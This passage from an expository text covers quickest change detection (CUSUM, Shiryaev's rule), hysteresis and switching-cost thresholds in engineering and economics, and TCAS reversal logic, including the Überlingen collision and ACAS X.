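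Repeated votes have the opposite effect. The camera described earlier runs at 30 frames a second and delivers each independent vote three times. A designer who set the alarm threshold at 6 and treated the frames as independent would expect a false alarm every 23 seconds but get one every 1.4 seconds.

*KAISEN* (2026) measured the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay in software that monitors clinical risk models for drift, using 48 test runs. Doubling the CUSUM threshold raised the average gap between false alarms from 10 batches of patients to 52. The average delay rose from 1.46 batches to 2.87, so a degraded model scored about 3,400 patients before the alarm instead of 1,800. The monitor also detected the drift in 38 runs instead of 41. The average delay excludes the missed runs, so it understates how much the higher threshold slowed detection.

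Keeping past evidence helps when single observations are weak. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) tested ways to detect when a language model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with learned scores took 11 to 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) to raise the alarm in the cases it caught, while a detector that scored each token separately took 31. The theoretical minimum was about 1.3 tokens, so the learned scores were far from ideal.

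### What Lorden, Moustakides and Shiryaev proved

No single rule gives the shortest delay for every possible moment of change, so proving a rule optimal requires a criterion for comparing delays. Gary Lorden compared rules whose false alarms are at least a given time apart on average, and defined the best as the one with the smallest average delay in the worst case, when the moment of change and the observations before it are as unfavourable as possible. For CUSUM, the worst moment is when the sum is at zero, and the delays in the table above start from there. If the sum were at 3 when the pedestrian stepped off, an alarm at 6 would take about 7 frames instead of 13.

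Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that the detection delay of simple rules approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal, not just in the limit of rare false alarms.

Critics call Lorden's criterion too pessimistic because it allows for a change that comes at the worst time for the detector. In *Sequential change detection revisited*, Moustakides (2008) replies that the milder criteria assume the timing of the change does not depend on what the agent has observed. This assumption is false in many applications. For example, a pedestrian waiting for a gap in traffic decides when to cross partly from things the car's cameras also record. Moustakides also warns that simulations favour rules built on this assumption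 if the experimenter picks the moment of change without regard to the observations.

*On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems* (Shiryaev, 1963) takes a Bayesian approach. In the standard version, if the change hasn't happened yet, it has a known probability ρ of happening at each step. The agent tracks the probability p that the change has already happened. At each step, it raises p to p + (1 − p)ρ to allow for a new change, then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. It sounds the alarm when p reaches a threshold A. No other rule with the same probability of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

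When the alarm sounds, the probability that nothing has changed is at most 1 − A, so setting the threshold A to 99% keeps the chance of a false alarm within 1%. There is no lower boundary, because "nothing has changed yet" is never a final answer. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a noisy signal whose average shifted by one standard deviation. Cutting the probability of a false alarm a thousandfold, from 0.56% to 0.00056%, only about doubled the average detection delay, from 13.9 steps to 27.6.

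Shiryaev's rule suits a designer who knows how often changes happen. CUSUM does not require this rate, which can vary widely between settings. For example, pedestrians step into the road much more often outside a school than on a motorway.

### When "before" and "after" are unknown

All of these theorems assume that the distributions of the observations before and after the change are known. Designers often have data on normal conditions but not on the change itself. A test can instead estimate, at every step, which kind of change would best explain the recent observations, and use that estimate in the sum. As Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, such a test can match CUSUM's delay in the limit of rare false alarms, but in general it has to store every past observation instead of one number. Versions with a sliding window need less memory, but the designer has to choose the window length carefully.

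Normal conditions can also be hard to characterize. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proved an exponential lower bound on the time between false alarms for a CUSUM that monitors AI models in radio networks. In practice, false alarms came more often than the bound allowed, because the monitored score sometimes took extreme values and the calibration period was too short to show how often this happened.

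*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a worse problem in monitoring long dialogues with language models. In one experiment, performance fell from the first turn, so there was no period of normal behaviour for comparison. A second experiment removed this background decline and added drift on a schedule. A CUSUM tuned on one model caught only 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with a second model and 1 of 18 with a third. The monitor averaged its readings over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, six turns after the first scheduled change. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 of the 18 with the second model and 16 with the third, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues without drift.

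### Sound and unsound resets

CUSUM is optimal even though it discards its accumulated evidence every time it returns to zero. When the sum would fall below zero, the votes so far fit "nothing has changed yet" better than they fit any change in the past. The agent still has to watch for a change in the next frame or later, but the old frames can't help it do that. They came before any such change, so their probability is the same whether the change comes in the next frame or never comes, and the agent loses nothing by dropping them.

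Evidence *for* a hazard is different, because it concerns a change that may already have happened. The resetting counter from the vote example, now requiring six "hazard" votes in a row, takes 25 frames on average to detect a hazard and raises a false alarm every 1,958 frames. CUSUM with the alarm at 10 votes is faster, at 23 frames, and has less than a tenth as many false alarms, at one every 20,900 frames.

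Resets do still more damage when something unrelated to the hazard triggers them. If software restarts the sum whenever the object's label changes, and the label changes every five frames, the sum never reaches 6, even if every vote is for a hazard. Uber's test car in Tempe lost an object's tracking history when the object's label changed.

After a real change, some of what the agent knows is out of date, but seldom all of it. When the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the car should discard its estimate of her speed and keep what it knows about her position and size. *Trivium* (2026) recommends such a partial reset for controllers that store what they have learned about cause and effect. After CUSUM detects a change, the controller reopens only the affected parts of that knowledge where possible and keeps the evidence that still holds.

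### Forgetting at the rate the world changes

CUSUM and Shiryaev's rule look for one change, after which the agent acts. Many facts switch back and forth, like a lane that is blocked, then clear, then blocked again. For a state that switches at a known rate, the correct belief comes from a filter that discounts old evidence a little at every step. Let h be the probability that the state switches between one frame and the next. Before looking at the new frame, the agent replaces its probability p with

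(1 − h) × p + h × (1 − p),

and then applies Bayes' rule as usual. This pulls the belief slightly towards 50%. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, describe the two extremes. With h = 0 the filter becomes Wald's plain sum, and with h = 0.5 only the latest observation counts.

The pull is strongest when the agent is nearly certain, so its certainty has a ceiling. With h = 1%, no run of "clear" votes can bring the probability of a hazard below 0.75%. If "hazard" votes then arrive, the probability rises to 4%, 11%, 23%, 42% and 63%, passing one half at the fifth vote. A plain sum that started at even odds and took in 20 "clear" votes would need 20 "hazard" votes to return to even odds. The ceiling works much like CUSUM's return to zero, since both stop a long quiet period from building up certainty that later evidence has to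 undo.

The right amount of forgetting depends on h. With h = 0.1%, the same filter needs eight "hazard" votes instead of five to pass one half. When the road is clear, the probability that all the votes in a given run are wrong is 0.24% for five votes and 0.007% for eight, so the slower filter is much less likely to report a hazard that isn't there. *Analyzing dynamic decision-making models using Chapman-Kolmogorov equations* (2019) calculated how assuming the wrong rate affects performance. An observer who overestimates the rate discards good evidence and makes more mistakes from noise, while one who underestimates it adapts too slowly after a real change. On a road, hazards appear rarely and may then last for seconds, so a practical filter would use separate rates for their appearance and disappearance.

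Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, found two simpler substitutes for the exact filter. A *leaky* sum, which loses a fixed share of its value at every step, comes close to the exact filter when each observation is weak. When observations are strong, a plain sum with a cap does better. They also asked people to judge which of two triangles on a screen had produced a star. The correct triangle switched at a rate that the experimenters varied without telling the participants. As the rate changed, participants adjusted how much they relied on earlier stars, though imperfectly.

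## Hysteresis: using one threshold to start and another to stop

Even a good filter produces a belief that moves with every frame, so an action tied to a single threshold can keep switching on and off. Electrical engineers had the same problem with noisy voltages. In the 1930s the biophysicist Otto Schmitt built a circuit, now called a *Schmitt trigger*, that feeds part of its output back to its input, so that the threshold shifts when the output changes. The output might go high when the input rises above 3 volts and stay high until the input falls below 2. Between those levels the circuit keeps its last output, so a signal that wobbles around 2.5 volts doesn't switch it.

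The air conditioner described earlier, which starts at 25 °C and stops at 23 °C, works the same way. If the room warms by 1 °C in ten minutes with the machine off and cools by 1 °C in five minutes with it on, the machine starts once every 30 minutes. Narrowing the gap to 0.2 °C would keep the temperature steadier, but the machine would start every three minutes and its compressor would wear out sooner.

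The same method also works for beliefs. The table shows ten successive readings of the probability that a lane is blocked, for an agent that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Single threshold of 0.5 | off | on | off | on | off | on | on | on | off | on |
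| Start at 0.65, stop at 0.35 | off | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on |

The agent switches action seven times with the single threshold and once with the pair, but that switch comes five readings after the belief first passed 0.5. At ten readings a second, the delay is half a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres.

A small difference in one reading can also have a lasting effect. Macki, Nistri and Zecca (1993), in *Mathematical Models for Hysteresis*, point out that the output is very different depending on whether the input turns back just as it reaches a threshold or just before. If the seventh reading had been 0.64 instead of 0.68, the agent with two thresholds would not have acted at all.

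### Why a cost of switching leads to two thresholds

Let W_on(p) be the lowest expected cost from now on if the agent brakes during this frame, and W_off(p) the same cost if it doesn't. Neither includes the cost of changing over, which is K_start for starting to brake and K_stop for releasing the brakes. An agent that is not braking should start when

W_off(p) − W_on(p) > K_start,

and an agent that is already braking should release when

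W_off(p) − W_on(p) < −K_stop.

The left-hand side is the advantage of braking. Because it grows with the probability p of a hazard, each condition sets its own threshold on p, and the two thresholds differ whenever switching carries a penalty. While the advantage lies between −K_stop and K_start, the agent should continue what it is already doing.

If both costs are zero and the action doesn't alter the situation itself, the two thresholds are equal and the agent should decide based on its current belief alone. Hysteresis would then only delay a change that is already worthwhile.

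In practice, the penalty for switching actions varies a lot. It is far higher for changing an aircraft's climb to a descent mid-encounter than for releasing a car's brakes and braking again.

*Sequential tracking of an unobservable two-state Markov process under Brownian noise* (Muravlev, Urusov and Zhitlukhin, 2019) derives the best thresholds for an observer who must continuously report which of two states a signal is in. The signal flips at random times, and the observer sees it only through noise. The observer incurs a penalty of 1 per unit of time while the report is wrong, and a fixed penalty for each change of report. The best rule is to use the observations to update the probability of each state, and to apply two thresholds to that probability. In the paper's numerical example, the signal flips once every four time units on average, and changing the report carries the same penalty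 as being wrong for a quarter of a time unit. The observer should then switch to a state when its probability reaches 82%, and switch back when it falls to 18%.

An observer who could change the report only once, now or never, would break even at 59%. The threshold is higher, at 82%, because the belief may soon turn back, and the observer would then incur two penalties for little gain. If the penalty for a change equals 1.33 time units of error or more, the observer should never switch. Even certainty now is worth no more than that, because the belief goes out of date when the signal flips and the example discounts later losses.

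*A Brownian optimal switching problem under incomplete information* (Olofsson, 2015) applies the same two steps, filtering and then switching, to a manager who opens and closes a factory using noisy information. Better information never lowers the value the manager can achieve. *A Method for Computing Double Band Policies for Switching between Two Diffusions* (Avram and Karaesmen, 2009) calculates the two thresholds by starting from a single optimal switching level and working out how far apart the switching costs push the thresholds.

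### Dixit's firm

The best-known version of this result comes from economics. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that can make one unit of a product a year at a running cost of w. The firm pays K_start to enter the market and K_stop to leave. The price P changes randomly, typically by a fraction σ of its level each year, and the firm discounts the future at a rate r.

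Let V₀(P) be the value of the firm while it is idle and V₁(P) its value while it is producing. If the price has no upward or downward trend, these values satisfy

½σ²P²V₀″(P) = rV₀(P),

½σ²P²V₁″(P) + P − w = rV₁(P).

The left-hand sides are the firm's expected growth in value plus, if it is producing, its profit P − w. The right-hand sides are the return the owner could earn by investing the same value elsewhere. The growth term contains the second derivative V″ because random price movements change the average of a curved function of the price even when they don't change the average price.

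The solutions have the form

V₀(P) = A × P^a,

V₁(P) = (P − w)/r + B × P^(−b),

where a and b depend only on σ and r. The fraction in the second line is the value of producing for ever. The term with A is the value of being able to enter later, and the term with B is the value of being able to leave.

At the entry threshold P_H, the gain from entering equals the cost of entering, so V₁ − V₀ = K_start. Likewise, at the exit threshold P_L, V₀ − V₁ = K_stop. V₀ and V₁ must also have the same slope at each threshold, because otherwise the firm could do better by moving the threshold slightly. These conditions give four equations for the unknowns A, B, P_H and P_L, which a computer can solve.

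In one of Dixit's numerical cases, the running cost is 1, entry costs 4, exit is free, the discount rate is 2.5% and σ is 10% a year. A textbook firm would enter when the price reached 1.10, enough to cover the running cost and the interest on the entry cost, and leave when the price fell below 1. Dixit's firm enters at 1.47 and leaves at 0.77. It stays in business with the price up to 23% below its running cost, although leaving is free, because it would have to pay 4 again to come back. The right threshold for stopping an action therefore depends partly on what it would take to start again.

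Firms seem to behave this way. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, notes that they wait to invest until prices are well above long-run average cost, then stay in business at a loss for long periods. The result doesn't depend on this particular kind of random price, since *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds the same effect under a broad class of assumptions about how conditions change.

### Small costs, wide gaps

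One might expect a tiny switching cost to justify only a tiny gap, but Dixit (1991), in *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, found that the gap matters even when little of the cost is irreversible. In the entry and exit model, it grows with the cube root of the switching costs. For the firm above, each threshold lies roughly

(¾ × σ² × w² × (K_start + K_stop))^(1/3)

from the running cost. With a total switching cost of 4, this gives 0.31, so the gap is about 0.62 wide, against an exact value of 0.70. If the switching cost falls to 0.004, a thousandth as much, the gap shrinks only tenfold, to about 0.06. An entry cost of less than half a percent of a year's running costs is enough to justify thresholds 6% apart.

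The cube root comes from a trade-off between staying with the wrong action and switching too often. If each threshold is a distance d from the break-even point, the loss per unit of time from staying with the wrong action is proportional to d. A random walk takes a time proportional to d² to cross the gap between the thresholds, so the loss per unit of time from switching is proportional to K/d². The sum of the two losses is smallest when d is proportional to the cube root of K.

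*Switching Cost Models as Hypothesis Tests* (2018) finds still slower growth, as a fourth root, when an agent incurs a penalty for revising a stated estimate that can take any value. Small errors cause little loss because the loss grows with the square of the error. The agent should therefore tolerate larger errors before revising, much as a statistician keeps a hypothesis until there is enough evidence to reject it.

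*Consumption and Investment with Multiple Job-Switching Opportunities* (2026) shows that when switching is free, a worker who always takes the best job at that instant may need to switch infinitely many times while two jobs are almost equally good, which is impossible in practice. With small switching costs, the worker loses at most an amount proportional to the cube root of the cost. A computer that decides ten times a second can switch at every decision.

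### Waiting before an act that cannot be undone

The firm's reluctance to enter reflects *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open while more information comes in. A software agent might be 90% sure that a dataset is a duplicate. Deleting a duplicate saves 20, and deleting the only copy loses 100. Deleting now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8 on average, so an agent that compares only the expected gains and losses of deleting would delete it. If waiting a day costs 1 in storage and reveals whether the dataset is a duplicate, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 1 = 17 on average.

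Now suppose a backup lets the agent undo a mistaken deletion the next day at a loss of 5. Deleting at once is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 = 17.5, slightly more than waiting. The agent's belief is the same in both cases, and only the loss from undoing a mistake has changed. The agent should delete at once if that loss is less than 10, and wait if it is more.

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) gives a formula for the option value when an investment can never be undone, and finds that it may be right to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. The best threshold is almost exactly twice the cost, for example, if that cost is fixed, the discount rate is 2.5%, and the project's value fluctuates by about 16% a year without a trend. At the other extreme, *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* (Davis and Cairns, 2015) shows that an investor who can undo everything should invest as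 soon as the current cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the capital, because the investor can leave before any later losses arrive.

In these models, the investor can still act later if waiting turns out to be a mistake. A car approaching a pedestrian can put off braking only until braking would no longer help. After that, the decision not to brake is irreversible, while a car that has braked can usually speed up again. Option value then favours braking early, so the upper threshold, which triggers braking, should fall over time, as it does in a sequential test with a deadline. Dixit's high entry threshold would be wrong for a brake controller because it could delay braking until too late.

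### Switching between controllers

Control engineers adopted hysteresis to solve a different problem. An aircraft or a chemical plant may behave in one of several ways, and no single controller suits them all. A program called a *supervisor* runs a model of each possibility, tracks each model's accumulated prediction error, and uses the controller paired with the model that has the lowest error. If two models have similar errors, noise can make the supervisor switch controllers constantly.

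Morse, Mayne and Goodwin (1992), in *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control*, re-examined an algorithm in which a supervisor switches controllers only when another controller's score is lower by at least a fixed margin h. Their main result is that switching stops after a finite number of changes, as long as at least one score stays bounded. The argument is short when scores can only grow. When the supervisor drops a controller, that controller's score is at least h above the lowest. The supervisor can choose it again only when its score is the lowest, so the lowest score must have risen by at least h in the meantime. With five controllers, a margin of 2 and a best score that never exceeds 20, the supervisor can return to each controller at most ten times, so it makes at most 55 selections, including the first selection of each.

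The method also works with regions instead of scores. *Control Using Logic-Based Switching* (Morse, 1995) describes a system that no smooth, unchanging controller can bring to rest. The supervisor divides the system's states into four overlapping regions, each with its own controller. It changes controller only when the state leaves the current region. Because the regions overlap, the state has to travel some distance before the next change, which rules out rapid switching back and forth.

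Under continuing noise, the scores in the 1992 result usually keep growing and switching may never stop, so it matters how much switching a system can tolerate. Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), start from the known fact that switching among controllers can make a system unstable even if each controller would keep it stable on its own. Each controller shrinks its own measure of the remaining error, but the error may be larger by the next controller's measure. If the error measure halves every second between switches, and a switch can multiply it by up to 4, the system is sure to settle when switches are more than two seconds apart.

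The simplest safeguard is a fixed *dwell time*, a minimum period between one switch and the next. Hespanha and Morse proved that, for linear systems, it is enough for the gaps to be long on average. Their condition is that the number of switches in any interval of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τ,

where τ is the average dwell time and N₀ allows for short bursts. With τ at 2 seconds and N₀ at 5, the supervisor may switch ten times in ten seconds, but no more than 305 times in ten minutes. For any family of stable linear systems in a bounded, closed set, some value of τ is long enough to guarantee that errors die away exponentially, whatever the size of N₀.

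They then showed that hysteresis can enforce such an average. Their supervisor changes controller when the current score is at least 1 + h times the best one, and the scores gradually forget old errors. The guaranteed average dwell time is

τ = ln(1 + h) / (m × f),

where m is the number of controllers and f is the rate of forgetting. With five controllers, scores that forget 10% a second and a margin of 50%, it is 0.8 seconds. Forgetting at half the rate doubles it. If the margin is large enough for the rate of forgetting, all the signals in the system stay bounded under any bounded noise. The proof assumes that one of the supervisor's models matches the real process, so it gives no protection against a situation the designer left out.

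### Hysteresis compared with suppression

A fixed dwell time is a form of suppression, because the supervisor ignores all evidence until the period ends. Hespanha and Morse warn that this can fail badly in nonlinear systems, where the state may grow without limit in a finite time. For example, if x starts at 2 and grows at a rate of x² per second, it becomes infinite after half a second, so a supervisor that must keep the wrong controller in charge for one second would act too late. With hysteresis, the supervisor can switch as soon as the wrong controller's score is bad enough.

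The ten belief readings show the same difference. If an agent uses a single threshold of 0.5 and blocks any further change for five readings after each switch, the action starts at the second reading and stops at the ninth, which makes two switches instead of seven. If the belief then jumps to 0.99 at the tenth reading, the agent can't respond until the fifteenth. An idle agent that starts at 0.65 and stops at 0.35 would respond immediately.

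Suppression's one advantage is that it limits the rate of switching however noisy the readings are. If the belief alternated between 0.3 and 0.7, the agent with two thresholds would switch at every reading, while the blocking rule would allow at most one switch every six readings. A designer can combine the two by briefly raising the threshold instead of blocking the action. For example, for half a second after releasing the brakes, the car might need a belief of 0.9 to brake again instead of 0.65, so only strong evidence would make it brake.

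### Quick to start and slow to release

The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the break-even point. In the ten readings, an agent that starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.35 switches once, at the second reading, with no delay. All the stability comes from the low stopping threshold. The drawback is that false alarms last longer. If the belief passed 0.5 by chance and then settled at 0.45, the agent would keep acting indefinitely.

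This design suits an action that does little harm if continued but is dangerous to begin late, such as braking for a pedestrian. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the starting threshold should be near 1% and the release threshold below that. The designer has to check that the belief can fall below the release threshold. The filter described earlier, which assumes a 1% chance of a change in every frame, never gives a hazard a probability below 0.75%, so a car with a release threshold of 0.5% would never release the brakes.

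A slow release also helps when the action changes the quantity that triggered it. Consider a car that brakes when it would need a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared to stop in time, and releases the brakes when it would need only 3. At 20 metres per second, it starts braking 40 metres from an obstacle. After one second of braking at 8 metres per second squared, it is travelling at 12 metres per second with 24 metres left, and the required deceleration has fallen to 3. The car releases the brakes, coasts for 0.8 seconds and brakes again 14.4 metres from the obstacle. The required deceleration fell only because the car braked, while the obstacle stayed where it was. It would be better to release the brakes only when the car has stopped or the obstacle has probably gone.

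The release condition also has to distinguish a danger that has passed from a measurement that has become unusable. On Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, the stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to accept as valid, although the aircraft was still stalled.

In some cases the best policy has only one threshold. Xia and Yao (2026), in *Optimal Two-Mode Switching with Setup Costs for a Controlled Ornstein–Uhlenbeck Process*, study switching between two modes that affect how the situation develops, with a different cost for switching in each direction. One application is an advertising campaign, where the intensive mode gradually raises customers' goodwill but costs more to run. Depending on the costs, the best policy is to use two thresholds, to switch in one direction only, or to stay in one mode permanently. If ending the intensive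 campaign costs more than running it forever, the advertiser should never end it. One-way switching is right only if going back could never be worth its cost.

The opposite design, slow to start and quick to stop, suits actions that do harm while they last. A lane-keeping system that steers against the driver should need strong evidence to begin and should give way at the first sign that the driver is steering on purpose. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) found a similar pattern in a model of a firm that pays for research without knowing whether or when it will succeed. As in Dixit's model, the firm should start only above the break-even level. But it may also be right to abandon the research quickly when its prospects decline, sometimes while expected profit is still positive.

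## Aircraft collision avoidance: computing when to alert and when to reverse

Large airliners carry a computer, TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), that orders the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is about to come too close. It is the last safeguard if air traffic controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. It must decide when to act, in which direction, and sometimes whether to change "descend" to "climb" after the manoeuvre has begun.

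TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and times the replies to measure their distance. The replies usually include altitude. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until closest approach, which the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls the main parameter for issuing alerts. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the crew to the other aircraft when about 48 seconds are left. If the predicted vertical gap is too small, it issues an order to manoeuvre, called a *resolution advisory*, at about 35 seconds.

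To choose the direction, the computer predicts the result of a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the one that gives more separation. It assumes the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of g. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

With this standard response, an aircraft ordered to climb at 1,500 feet per minute gains about 700 feet in 35 seconds. If the order comes 10 seconds before closest approach, the aircraft gains less than 90 feet by then, and if it comes 5 seconds before, the aircraft gains nothing.

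Early orders are often unnecessary. TCAS projects each aircraft's path in a straight line, so an aircraft climbing towards an assigned altitude 1,000 feet below another may seem to be on a collision course until it levels off. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that in more than four years of US monitoring, most advisories came during normal, safe operations. About half involved aircraft intentionally flying 500 feet apart vertically in visual conditions.

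A reversal first has to undo the manoeuvre already under way. Engineers usually assume that a pilot responds to a reversal after 2.5 seconds and accelerates at 0.35 g. Under those assumptions, an aircraft descending at 1,500 feet per minute needs more than nine seconds just to return to the altitude it was at when the reversal came.

A reversal can also do harm when both crews obey. *SIR Final Report* (Chabert, 2004), a study for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, describes an aircraft that has climbed past its assigned altitude. TCAS orders the pilot to keep climbing just as the pilot starts back down. It then reverses the order to "descend" just as the pilot begins to obey the first one. Because the pilot's response lags behind each order, the vertical gap between the aircraft can shrink.

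But if one crew moves against its order, a reversal may be the only way to avoid a collision.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 60 passengers were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on courses that crossed at right angles. One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. The table is based on *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

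| Time | Seconds to collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS announces traffic in both cockpits |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's pilot pushes the nose down in the same second |
| 21:34:58 | 34 | The Boeing's pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
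| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear the message |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died. TCAS issued its orders when the aircraft were 7.1 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, or 36 seconds apart at that speed. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so TCAS ordered it to descend.

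In the Tupolev, the copilot said that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying briefly pulled back on the controls, then pushed forward again after the controller's second instruction. The aircraft's operations manual ranked controllers' instructions above TCAS, and the international rules were unclear. EUROCONTROL's simulations showed that TCAS's original orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller instructed otherwise.

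### Why TCAS did not reverse its orders

Both aircraft had version 7.0 of TCAS II, which could reverse its orders. The BFU lists four conditions for a reversal:

- At least nine seconds have passed since the first order.
- At least four seconds remain before the predicted collision.
- The new directions would give more separation at closest approach than the old ones, and more than 100 feet.
- The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in altitude, in the new direction.

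The first condition suppresses reversals, and together the four are meant to prevent frequent reversals, which would undermine pilots' trust. At Überlingen, the two time limits still left 23 seconds for a reversal, but the altitude conditions prevented one because the aircraft were descending at similar rates and were less than 100 feet apart in altitude eight seconds before the collision. The last condition blocked a reversal because the aircraft were so close in altitude, even though that closeness made a reversal necessary.

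Another weakness was that, according to Chabert, only the computer in the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. The addresses in the BFU report show that this was the Tupolev. Its TCAS computer recorded that the aircraft was descending against its order, but did not use this to decide whether to reverse, because the version 7.0 reversal logic assumed that an aircraft was following its own order.

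Twenty-two seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster. If it had ordered a climb instead, the standard response would have put the Boeing about 300 feet higher by the time of the collision than when the order came. The Tupolev, descending at about 2,000 feet per minute, would have been about 700 feet lower. TCAS would also have ordered the Tupolev's crew to descend, as the controller had.

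EUROCONTROL's analysts had found the flaw in early 2000 and drafted a correction that year. When they simulated Überlingen with the correction, TCAS reversed its orders and the aircraft passed safely if the Boeing's crew obeyed. The BFU does not list the reversal logic among the causes of the accident, but EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) calls it a contributory factor.

### What version 7.1 changed

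The revised standard, version 7.1, was approved in June 2008, almost six years after the collision. It includes an improved form of the correction, which Chabert describes in detail. The computer now checks whether its own aircraft is moving against its order. By itself, this check would work only when the aircraft moving against its order had the lower address, or about half the time. The computer also predicts how far apart the aircraft will pass vertically, whatever the crews are doing. If the predicted separation stays too low over several updates, the computer may reverse its order. It requires several updates so that one noisy reading doesn't trigger a reversal.

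The correction also relaxes the 100-foot condition when both aircraft are climbing or descending together. When TCAS has told the aircraft to cross in altitude, the correction makes reversals harder, to allow time to see whether the crews are obeying. The standard had therefore made reversals too hard in the first situation and too easy in the second, and a single change to the 100-foot limit could not have fixed both.

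Chabert measured the benefit with a *risk ratio*, the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS divided by the number without it. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simulations based on European traffic, the correction reduced the risk ratio from 19.0% to 16.8% when one crew ignored TCAS's orders. When both crews complied, the ratio was 2.3% with or without the correction. Getting crews to comply therefore reduces the risk far more than improving the reversal logic.

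The problem was uncommon but not negligible. Chabert estimated that about once in 210,000 flight hours, an aircraft in European airspace would encounter a late reversal while the other aircraft manoeuvred against its order. FlightGlobal reports that a later EUROCONTROL study found eight other cases of the flaw in Europe over five years, in which only chance prevented a collision.

### ACAS X: computing the policy from a model

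*Safety analysis of upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009) notes that the reversal rules in version 7.0 depended partly on engineering judgment. Engineers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed a different method, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), for the FAA. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe a process in which the designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer works out when to alert.

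The first component is a probabilistic model of both aircraft. It divides their possible positions and speeds into as many as 10 million states and gives the probability of each next state for every advisory. These probabilities allow for pilots who respond late.

The designers then assign a very large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an advisory. Reversing an advisory or strengthening it, for example from "descend" to "increase descent", adds a further penalty. To apply the reversal penalty, the calculation has to include which advisory is in force.

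The computer then solves the Bellman equation from the section on Wald's test, working backwards from the moment of a potential collision. With t seconds left, the expected cost of advisory a in state s is

Q(s, a, t) = cost of a in s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, t − 1).

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the sum covers all possible next states. V is the smallest Q over all advisories, including the option of no advisory. The calculation takes about ten minutes on one thread of a desktop computer, and the resulting table is about 300 megabytes.

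In flight, the computer uses new sensor readings every second to update b(s), its probability for each state. It looks up the costs in the table, weights them by these probabilities, and chooses the advisory with the lowest

Σ b(s) × Q(s, a, t).

The computer does the heavy calculation in advance, so each decision in flight takes only an update of the belief and a table lookup.

### A small worked example

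Suppose altitude comes in equal steps. In each unit of time, our aircraft drifts up one step with probability ¼, down one step with probability ¼, and otherwise stays level. A "climb" advisory adds one step up to this movement, and a "descend" advisory adds one step down. The other aircraft stays level. The penalty is 1 for each unit of time with an advisory and 100 for being at the same altitude at the end. Reversing adds no penalty. Working backwards gives this policy.

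| Time units left | Same altitude | One step above or below | Two or more steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 4 | Wait | Alert | Wait |
| 1 to 3 | Alert | Alert | Wait |

With four units left, the aircraft should wait if it is at the same altitude as the other aircraft, but alert if it is one step away. At the same altitude, waiting has a lower expected cost than alerting (2.56 versus 2.75) because the aircraft may soon drift up or down, which would make the better direction clear. One step above, the better direction is already clear, so climbing has a lower expected cost than waiting (1.59 versus 1.75).

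ACAS X has a similar delay. Kochenderfer and colleagues found that when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it can be best to wait and see which ends up higher. Waiting avoids some unnecessary alerts and some advisories that would later need reversing. The finding surprised many people who had worked on TCAS, which has no such delay.

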